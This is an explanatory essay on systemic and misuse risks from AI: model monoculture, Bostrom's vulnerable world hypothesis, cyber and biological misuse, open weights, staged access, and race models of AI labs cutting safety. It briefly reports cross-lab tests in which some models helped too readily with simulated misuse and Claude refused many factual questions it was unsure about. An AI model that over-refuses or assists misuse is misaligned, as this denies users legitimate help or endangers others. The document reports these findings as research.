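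*AI and systemic risk*, published in World Commerce Review, looks for externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in a decision. Monoculture is a good example. A bank that chooses the most popular model gets a good tool but makes the whole system slightly more uniform, and other banks and their customers bear most of the cost of that uniformity. Competition alone therefore gives each bank too little reason to choose a different model.

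The report gives advice and doesn't show that AI has already caused a financial crisis. Banks that use the same model may also give it different data, instructions and goals, which would make their decisions less alike.

### What large providers do better

A few large providers can often fix problems faster than many small ones. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free piece of software that programmers had built into thousands of products. It was a monoculture, although no dominant company was behind it. Large cloud companies had security teams working on the flaw within hours. Many smaller organisations didn't know they were using Log4j, and a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

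Users of the same open-weight model also share its flaws, and those flaws are harder to fix for everyone. The developer of a hosted model can correct a dangerous flaw for every customer the same day it is discovered, but the developer of an open model can publish a corrected version without being able to make anyone install it.

The ability to change every copy at once is also a risk. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. Providers can limit this risk by updating a small share of machines first, although that leaves the others unprotected for longer when the update fixes an urgent flaw.

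A large provider can cause less disruption in total and still create a worse emergency. Suppose a hundred hospitals each run their own AI system, which is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. A shared provider that is unavailable 0.1% of the time would cut this to about nine hours. With separate systems, typically one hospital is without its system at any moment and its neighbours can take its patients, while ten would almost never fail together. With the shared provider, all hundred lose their system at the same time, for about nine hours a year. The shared provider is plainly better for writing letters, but it might not be for emergency care unless the hospitals can manage without it.

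### Which kinds of distribution bring independence

The number of companies or brands is a poor guide to how independent AI systems are, because many products are built on the same base model. In Kim and colleagues' study, two Meta models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. This isn't surprising, since one was based on a close relative of the other. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so in 99.9% of such cases, and no public statement connects them. A hospital that bought one to check the other would have learned almost nothing from their agreement.

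Different kinds of distribution protect against different failures.

| What is distributed | What it protects against | What can still fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Many products built on one hosted model | The failure of one product's maker | The model, its host and every error it makes |
| Many local copies of one open model | Outages, price rises and withdrawal of the service | All copies, if the model has a hidden flaw |
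| Different developers' models on one cloud | A developer's faulty update | All the models, if the cloud fails |
| Different models on different clouds | Most outages | Models with similar errors, and the supply of new chips |
| AI alongside trained people or simpler software | Errors that most AI models share | Both, if people have stopped working without AI |

Even teams that work separately can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Today's AI developers train their models on much the same public text and use similar methods, which may be partly why the models make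 similar mistakes.

Distributing control over AI doesn't guarantee technical variety, and a single authority can create variety deliberately. NASA's Space Shuttle had four main computers running identical software and a fifth running software written by a different company, in case the other four shared a fault. A government with one public AI project could similarly keep a second model trained on different data. Fifty independent companies, however, might all choose the same supplier because it was the best.

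Independent control matters more when the shared failure comes from a decision, such as a company changing its model's values or ending service to a country. Customers can limit the harm by keeping another developer's model ready, but only if they have tested it on their own work and can get enough computing power when other customers are switching too.

Human staff are the backup least like an AI model, but people lose skills they don't use. A hospital could have its staff work without AI for one day a month, as ships' crews hold lifeboat drills. The drills would slow the hospital down and might not prove useful for a decade, so hospitals that compete on cost would be tempted to stop them.

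## Wide access to AI and the risk of catastrophic misuse

Spreading control of AI could make a coup or a shared failure less likely, but it would also give powerful tools to more people, a few of whom may want to kill on a large scale. If one of them could do irreparable damage with a capable model, control by a small, careful group might be safer than any system of shared control. This argument for narrow control depends on how destructive AI-assisted attacks could become and how well everyone else could defend themselves.

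### A discovery anyone could misuse

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist who discovers this can't keep it secret for long, because warning colleagues would spread the idea and others would eventually work it out. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Only nine states have such weapons.

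Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably stop every small group, states have no reliable way to solve problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

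Reducing the number of dangerous people would help surprisingly little. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilisation if enough of them used it, but nobody knows how many it would take, and every tenfold range is equally likely. Halving the group from 8,000 to 4,000 then helps only if the number needed lies between those two figures. This lowers the risk by

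log 2 / log 8,000 ≈ 8%

which is in line with Bostrom's own estimate of 5 or 10%.

AI could help someone discover a "black ball", Nick Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, or help many people use one. The risk that at least one person causes a disaster grows with the number who can. Defenders would have to counter every cheap weapon that AI could design, because an attacker needs only one that works. Nuclear deterrence has held partly because so few states have to be deterred. Even a perfect defence would take time to install everywhere, and nobody can withdraw a model that millions of people have downloaded. If AI can make such destructive weapons cheap, it is hard to see how a society could avoid a period in which few people control the strongest systems.

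Bostrom also describes technologies that would tempt states to strike first, or give millions of people a small selfish reason to do something harmful. Limiting public access to AI would do little about the first kind, since states would still have access.

### Surveillance and the charge of tyranny

Bostrom sees little hope in stopping technological development, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but doubts that this would be enough. He thinks general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing and global governance strong enough to make every state comply.

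He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts anything suspicious to human officers, who can send a drone or a police unit. If this cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. A single state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be a haven for attackers, so a global authority would have to make it comply.

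Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, treat Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as a dramatic example of how uncritical thinking about security can lead to "pervasive planetary surveillance". Bostrom acknowledges much of the danger, writing that such powers could protect despots from rebellion and that political progress might end if an ideology or special interest captured a world government. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* is a critical essay, but its author accepted in an online exchange that Bostrom offers one reason for surveillance, not an overall verdict.

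Bostrom therefore doesn't recommend tyranny, contrary to what some critics say, but his remedy could make it more likely. Suppose a surveillance system cut the risk of devastation from 10% to 2% but added a 10% risk of permanent dictatorship. The system would be worth having only if the dictatorship were less than 80% as bad as the devastation. Bostrom's paper doesn't attempt this comparison, and people who take lock-in seriously may well decide against the system.

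A surveillance state might also create some of the people it was meant to catch. Ćirković suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. By the arithmetic above, repression that doubled the residual would raise the risk by only about 8%, so the effect would have to be very large to defeat Bostrom's argument by itself.

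Narrower measures would carry less risk of tyranny. Bostrom suggests background checks in some biological laboratories. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine that makes DNA. These measures also concentrate control, but they leave most people free to use AI.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even without stronger policing. He thinks many disagreements about catastrophic risk stem from different beliefs about which of these worlds we live in. The question is hard to settle safely, because a scientist who proved that an easy recipe for ruin exists would have created the danger. But the answer depends partly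 on circumstances, as Nielsen also points out, so a society can make itself less vulnerable. Whether a virus causes a pandemic, for example, depends on how well people's immune systems can respond.

### Attack and defence in computing

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. Companies earn more from new features than from fixing flaws, and other people often bear the losses when an attacker exploits a flaw. If AI makes programming nearly free, companies will no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws. AI could also help engineers prove mathematically that important software does what it should. Small organisations that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch their networks continuously.

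These arguments concern the long run, and Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI before defenders do. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and they expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets (beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Their letter also described a "defenders' window", in which AI could help fix weaknesses that had built up over years (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)). Some signatories stand to gain from a sense of urgency because they sell security products or the AI used in them, but they are also unusually well placed to observe attacks.

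Barak adds that defence will have the advantage in many settings if good actors have far more computing power than bad ones and use it wisely. This assumes that those with the most computing power are the good actors, which people worried about concentrated power doubt.

Cheap cyberattacks on weak targets fall well short of Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. A wave of attacks on hospitals could kill many people, but hospitals can often recover and fix the flaw. Cyberattacks seem more like a serious and growing harm than a threat to civilization, unless they disable the power and food supplies of many countries for months.

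### Attack and defence in biology

Biological attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and they have to avoid detection throughout. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks failed, and it killed people with nerve gas instead. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a single army scientist had sent them. An expert with access to a laboratory doesn't need AI, so the larger worry is that AI could bring many more people up to an expert's level.

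Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to AI models or only the internet, then gave both groups the same harmless tasks in a real laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that is not statistically significant.

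Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to measure moderate effects reliably. A rough 95% range for the difference in completion rate runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the rate. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Small gains on single steps can add up. In a job with five independent steps, raising the chance of success at each from 55% to 69% would raise the share of people who finish from 5% to 16%.

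The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026, or about people who already have some training.

Developers now rate their own models as more dangerous. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating one of its products, as a precaution, as having "high" biological capability. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds, which covers help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers help with new chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the rating but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability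 before it happened. These ratings are companies' judgements about what a model might enable, and companies have reasons both to be cautious and to avoid a rating that would delay a product.

Barak is less sure of the balance between attack and defence in biology than in computing. He lists defences that would also help against natural pandemics, such as early detection of viruses, rapid vaccines and better protective equipment, and he also supports screening DNA orders. Because open models keep improving, he sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to "buy time" for these defences.

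### The dispute over code-breaking research

A dispute in December 2026 showed how hard it is to restrict a dangerous capability that defenders also need. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and government secrets, and its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough to break it. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and not yet in use, so the discovery did no harm and may have prevented some.

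Later findings affected systems that people use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government, and said that the findings were no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had urged a faster move to those standards.

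Accounts differ over whether the government also tried to stop the research. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research. Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA had disputed the claim that it asked for a pause, after similar reports elsewhere. The two companies announced no pause in their statement. They had restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and begun to strengthen safeguards against their models helping with new attacks.

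The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many people without that commercial interest would accept this reasoning. The argument is strongest if rivals are close behind. If they were years behind and relied on theft, a pause could give defenders a lot more time.

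VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He considers this smart and proactive, though he likens it to "a secret regulatory regime". The secrecy may keep dangerous details from attackers, but courts, legislators and voters can't contest decisions they don't know about. Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether a government held back a model because the model was dangerous or because the government wanted to be its only user.

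### Control against distribution

Barak describes a conflict between two groups of safety measures. Fear of misuse leads people to restrict access to the best models, keep research secret and oppose open weights. Fear of concentrated power leads people to favor wide access and more transparency about how governments and companies use AI. Measures against one danger can worsen the other, and Barak doubts that either extreme would work well. He would keep restrictions narrow and aim them at specific, measurable risks.

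Panic could also lead to a broad restriction. In one of Barak's scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government responds by keeping all new models from the public, and soon only laboratories and security agencies can use the strongest ones.

Barak thinks monitoring could allow wide access without giving up much safety. If the only risk is a refusal, a foreign intelligence officer has little reason not to ask an American model for help, but with monitoring, the request might expose the whole operation. Barak would have AI systems do the monitoring under strict rules, so that no human reads people's conversations, though users would still have to trust whoever wrote the rules.

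Some people reply that no safeguards are good enough to release the strongest models to the public. Barak answers that using them inside companies to build their successors, or for national security, is at least as risky, and that faults are easier to miss there than when millions of people use the model. This is a good reason to be stricter about internal use, but both internal use and public release could still be too dangerous. Barak's employer, OpenAI, makes money from wide access, but his argument would apply to its competitors too.

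### Adapting to capabilities that will spread

Restricting an AI capability gets harder as more people become able to train models that have it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government that tried to control a fixed level of capability would have to supervise more and more developers, perhaps eventually including private individuals. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, removing a model's knowledge of virology to keep it from helping terrorists would also keep it from helping medical students with the subject.

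Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability once it has spread. Suppose a criminal wants to use AI to write convincing personal emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing secrets. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy by storing false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them. If each of these three kinds of measure halved the expected harm, only an eighth would remain. In practice, more may remain, because an organisation that is bad at one of them is probably bad at the others too.

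Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email often has too little information to determine whether the user is a salesperson or a thief, whereas the recipient's email filter has access to much more. They also think a policy of restricting AI to a few actors is brittle, because one leak can defeat it.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for faster work on protective technologies, such as cleaner indoor air, vaccines and more secure software. This "defensive acceleration" is close to what Bostrom recommends, but Buterin wants it to make a central authority less necessary. Nielsen objects that neither of them explains who would pay. A company that develops a better air filter earns money from each sale, but not from the infections it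 prevents among people who never bought one, so markets produce too little protection. Nielsen suggests new ways of financing safety, or a tax on AI companies for the harm their models do, including those released openly.

Firms and countries may pay part of the cost of resilience themselves if they come to see it as a competitive advantage, as Jackson recommends. Progress has been slow. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents, although almost a quarter were already using agents at least moderately.

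### Where defence is slow

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks governments should make better use of the delay before a new capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". When a dangerous ability first appears in the most advanced models, few people have access to it, and society can prepare before cheaper or open models have it too.

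Whether the delay is long enough depends on how fast people repair what is vulnerable. If a share m of the organisations still at risk fix the problem each month, the share still exposed after t months is

(1 − m)ᵗ

| Share fixing the problem each month | Still exposed after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 2% | practically 0 |
| 30% | 34% | 12% | 1% |
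| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 2% | 94% | 89% | 78% |

Open models lag by six or seven months in hacking and cyber defence, which is plenty of time for organisations as fast as those in the top row, perhaps the large cloud companies. Hospitals and waterworks may be closer to the bottom row, because they have few specialists and can't easily switch off old equipment. Another six months would do little for them unless somebody paid for the repairs and sent people to help.

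Encryption is also slow to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their move to the new standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, but they have far more engineers than most organisations. Even a successful move can't protect encrypted messages that an enemy has already recorded and can decrypt later.

Defenders may have even less time to respond to a biological attack. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and governments have since discussed a target of 100 days. If infections kept doubling every week, 100 cases would grow to about two million in 100 days. Detecting the outbreak three weeks earlier would cut that figure by a factor of eight. Protective masks and equipment for cleaning indoor air could help from the first day, but only if governments and employers had already bought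 them.

Bostrom doubts that people can count on acting in time. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Adaptation can still help, but this history suggests that it is a poor plan on its own against weapons that spread faster than any defence, and that some restrictions are justified in biology even if they would be excessive for ordinary software.

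### Open weights

Open-weight release is the hardest case because it can't be undone, and the developer can't monitor how people use the model or cut off their access. Bernardi and colleagues point out that small teams can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply once they have the weights. By 2024, people had already used open models to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. But open weights distribute decision-making power, let outside researchers examine models, and let a hospital or a small country run its defences without a foreign company's permission.

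Releasing a dangerous model by mistake could do far more harm if its weights are public. Suppose a model turns out to help attackers, who use it to do the same amount of harm every month until somebody stops them. A company that hosts the model might discover this and withdraw it after one month. If the weights were public and defences took three years to catch up, the total harm would be 36 times as great.

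This comparison overstates the harm of open release if someone else would soon publish a similar model. If an equally capable open model would have appeared four months later, the first developer is responsible for only four months of extra harm. But every developer can make this argument. If ten do, each will think its own release adds little, even though together they have determined when the capability becomes public. The argument is much more convincing when a comparable model is already available than when a developer expects one.

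Open models are usually behind the best closed ones, so their developers can often see what closed models of similar ability have enabled before releasing weights. A fairly narrow rule could therefore let developers release weights freely unless closed models of similar ability were known to greatly help people cause mass deaths and defences were still missing. This rule would probably not restrict most open models. It would also require closed developers to publish what they learn about dangerous abilities, including those of models they use only internally. Developers in countries that ignored the rule could still release any model, which limits how much any one government can improve safety this way.

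### Staged and trusted access

Two policies fall between keeping a model secret and publishing its weights. In staged release, a developer gradually makes a model available to more people, while in trusted access, only approved people can use certain abilities. Developers often combine the two. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. At first, only trusted testers would have access to its most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

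| Form of access | Who can use the strongest abilities | Can the developer stop a misuser? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff, perhaps its government | Yes, unless the misuser is in charge | Outsiders can't defend themselves with the model or check it |
| Trusted access | Approved people and organisations | Usually | Somebody has to decide whom to trust |
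| Staged release | Approved users first, then the public | Usually | Slow defenders may not be ready in time |
| Monitored public access | Anyone who follows the rules | Often, if monitoring works | Less privacy, and some attackers go unnoticed |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | No | Mistakes are permanent |

Staged release works best where defenders can use a head start, as in software. A bank with early access can look for flaws in its own systems before criminals get the same model. Staged release also limits the developer's exclusive power, as long as the later stages happen. Trusted access suits biology better, because a vaccine researcher may need abilities that most people can do without for years, and fairly few people have such a need.

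Both policies give considerable power to whoever draws up the list. A company might favour large customers over the hospitals that most need protection, and a government might leave out journalists or foreign researchers who criticise it. An independent body could approve applicants under published rules and hear appeals from those it rejected. Each restriction could also expire on a set date unless the developer gave evidence that the danger remained. The list would still exclude some people who would have done good work, and might include a few who would not.

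## Rivalry between firms and between states

A company that decides who may use its AI has less power over the people it rejects if a rival offers them something similar. Competition therefore limits the power of the people who control AI, even without a regulator. It also gives companies and governments a reason to hurry and take less care over safety.

### How competition spreads control

A customer who dislikes a company's prices or its model's values can switch to a rival. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, so many people can do this by opening another website. Competition also pushes prices down. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Much of that fall came from better chips and methods, but a company without rivals could have kept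 more of the savings.

Rivals also have a reason to look for each other's faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Anthropic found some OpenAI models too willing to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer many factual questions when it was unsure.

Switching suppliers is harder for a business that has built its software around one AI model. If switching would cost $50,000 and the business plans two years ahead, its supplier can charge up to $25,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the business would save money by leaving. People who are affected by an AI but aren't its customers, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI, can't switch at all, however many AI companies there are.

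Competition in AI is weaker than one would expect from the number of companies, for several reasons. Developing a model costs about the same however many people use it, which favors companies with more customers. If a model costs $2 billion, a company with 100 million customers needs $20 from each to recover the cost, while one with 10 million needs $200. An early leader can also spend its extra income on more compute and use its better AI to build the next model. If progress is very fast, even a lead of weeks could become a large gap in ability. Finally, customers who switch developers may still depend on the same cloud or chip company.

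Some rivals own parts of each other. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring that October. If Google takes a customer worth $100 in profit from Anthropic, its stake in Anthropic loses $14, so it gains only $86. This slightly weakens Google's incentive to compete with Anthropic, and a 50% stake would weaken it much more. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers and make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers. But OpenAI and Anthropic might never have become serious competitors without the money and compute these partnerships provided.

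### Antitrust, interoperability and access to compute

Competition authorities can block mergers, ban restrictive contracts or make a dominant company share what its rivals need. In September 2025, an American judge who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised search declined to break up the company. He banned exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Merger law is hard to apply to influence that falls short of ownership. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft hadn't gained control of the company.

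Interoperability rules make switching cheaper. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 it will ban charges for switching. Companies sometimes adopt common standards voluntarily. For example, Anthropic published a standard way to connect models to outside tools in 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the next year. In the example above, halving the cost of switching would halve the extra amount the supplier could charge.

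Governments can also widen access to compute. A California law of September 2025 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. It could help universities and small companies, but it would have to be enormous to train a model that competes with the leading ones. Governments could also require chip and cloud companies to serve all AI developers on equal terms, so that suppliers can't choose who gets to compete.

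These remedies mostly help more companies compete. That spreads control, but it may be dangerous if companies win by neglecting safety.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

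A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team settles on a safety level of

s = µ/(en)

or on complete safety if that comes to 1 or more.

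Suppose two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, both have a safety level of 0.5. A team that lowers its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, so its expected payoff rises by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now 0.01 higher, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team changes its level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

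With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the added risk from the same cut in safety lowers a team's chance of success by only 0.002. The teams keep cutting until the safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. Each team then has a 4% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 20% if all five had chosen complete safety. Everyone would benefit from an agreement to choose complete safety, but each team would gain by breaking it.

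The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for other cases give these risks of disaster:

| Importance of skill (µ) and enmity (e) | Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
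| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the risk, while knowing more about capabilities never makes it lower than when teams know nothing about them. More teams usually increase the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

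In the model, there is a single race and one team wins everything. Jackson distinguishes five races between countries, including races to develop the most advanced AI, to use it throughout the economy and to gain military power from it. He expects the benefits to build up over years, which would make coming second less disastrous and give countries less reason to take risks. The model also lets a team be completely safe if it is careful enough, but nobody yet knows whether that is possible.

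### Models in which rivals slow down

Two models from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much competition is dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms may deploy AI too early in order to be first, or too late because they are waiting to learn from a rival's mistakes. Early deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

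*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two selfish firms can sometimes restrain themselves. In its model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, a firm that is ahead stops to let safety research or its rival catch up, because it would lose too much in a disaster. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

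Secrecy makes this restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite result in 2013, that information is dangerous, because they assumed that teams choose a safety level only once. A leader that sees a close rival can then only cut its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep adjusting, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond. This is closer to how AI companies behave, and it makes the powerful models they reportedly keep internal a greater concern.

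Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much danger a company would accept to avoid falling behind. The companies share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. One of N equal companies accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the risk added up over time, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a rule that bound all three companies and served their joint interest, the threshold for accepting the delay would be only 0.25%, because no company would lose ground to a rival.

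In this example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. If they raced, the chance would be 53% with two companies and 81% with four. Gan assumed the 75% and set κ to match it, and also assumed the share of compute that the three companies spend on research, so the example can't show how dangerous the real race is. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%.

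Gan also finds that companies would slow down if they immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, because none of them could get ahead. But publishing would help foreign rivals and people who want to misuse AI.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took more unsafe steps when they fell behind, which gives some support to the idea that losing a race is dangerous. The finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the risks fell only on the player who took them. A company might be more reckless than these players because the harm from its mistakes could fall on everyone.

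### Agreeing to slow down

In Gan's example, one careful company can't do much by itself. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of other leading AI companies soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to help develop the tools for it.

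Antitrust law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down. Users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they had illegally made such an agreement (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). A central complaint is that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

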